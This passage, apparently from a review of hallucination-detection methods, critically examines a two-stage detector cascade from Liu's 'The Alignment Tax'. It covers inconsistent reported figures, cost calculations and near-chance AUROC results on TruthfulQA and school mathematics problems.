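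The risk estimate, however, could be more informative than the detectors. The 600 test answers came from four small models and three datasets, and the hallucination rates on those datasets were 93%, 74% and 2.5%. Ranking the answers by dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91, far higher than any of the detectors. A router that recognizes the topic could use these differences, but it would help much less in a service where all the questions are similar.

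### The cascade in *The Alignment Tax*

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) proposes a cascade for models that tend to give the same answer each time they are asked a question. When Qwen3-14B answered each TruthfulQA question ten times, all ten answers were nearly the same for 40% of the questions. Semantic entropy is zero for those questions, whether the answer is right or wrong. The cascade therefore starts with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and needs only one answer.

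The system flags answers with very high token entropy and passes those with very low entropy. Answers in between go to a second detector, which measures how close the question's embedding is to those of other questions. A question far from the others suggests a subject the model may know little about. Further detectors could follow, but the main test used only these two, on 401 TruthfulQA questions.

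Liu gives several figures for the share of questions that token entropy settles on its own:

| Context | Share settled by token entropy |
|---|---|
| Cost calculation | 57.4% |
| Count in the main test | 228 of 401, or 56.9% |
| Estimate of running time | 75% |
| Demonstration with three detectors | 50% |

The first two probably describe the same result, with a small error in one of them. The 50% comes from a different setup that used each detector's median score as the threshold, so about half of the answers would fall on each side however good the detector was. Liu doesn't explain the 75%.

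The cost figures also need care. Liu reports cost savings of 57%, but also says that the cascade costs 71.6% as much as running both detectors on everything, which is a saving of 28%. If c₁ is the price of token entropy and c₂ the price of the embedding check, which runs on the remaining 43.1% of questions, the relative cost is:

(c₁ + 0.431 × c₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

This gives a relative computation of 0.716 if both checks need the same amount. But Liu describes token entropy as requiring no extra computation, in which case the figure is 0.431, a saving of 57%. The absolute saving is small either way, because the embedding check takes only about 2 milliseconds.

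Of the five reports, only this one compares a cascade with running all its detectors on the same answers. The AUROC was 0.538 for the cascade and 0.532 for running both detectors. Liu concludes that the two are statistically equivalent, but both are close to chance. In cross-validation, the cascade's AUROC was 0.486. A test with such weak detectors can't show whether a cascade would preserve a good detector's accuracy.

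Token entropy is also a risky first filter on these questions. In half of the 24 question categories that Liu analysed, it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.395. The cascade would accept many of those errors without running another detector. The problem was worse for larger models, with overall AUROC falling from 0.537 for Qwen3-4B to 0.490 for Qwen3-14B.

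Liu's best practical result comes from school mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of all the problems and 93.2% of the half with the lowest token entropy. That result didn't need the cascade, and the simpler rule of choosing the half with the shortest responses did better, at 96.0%.
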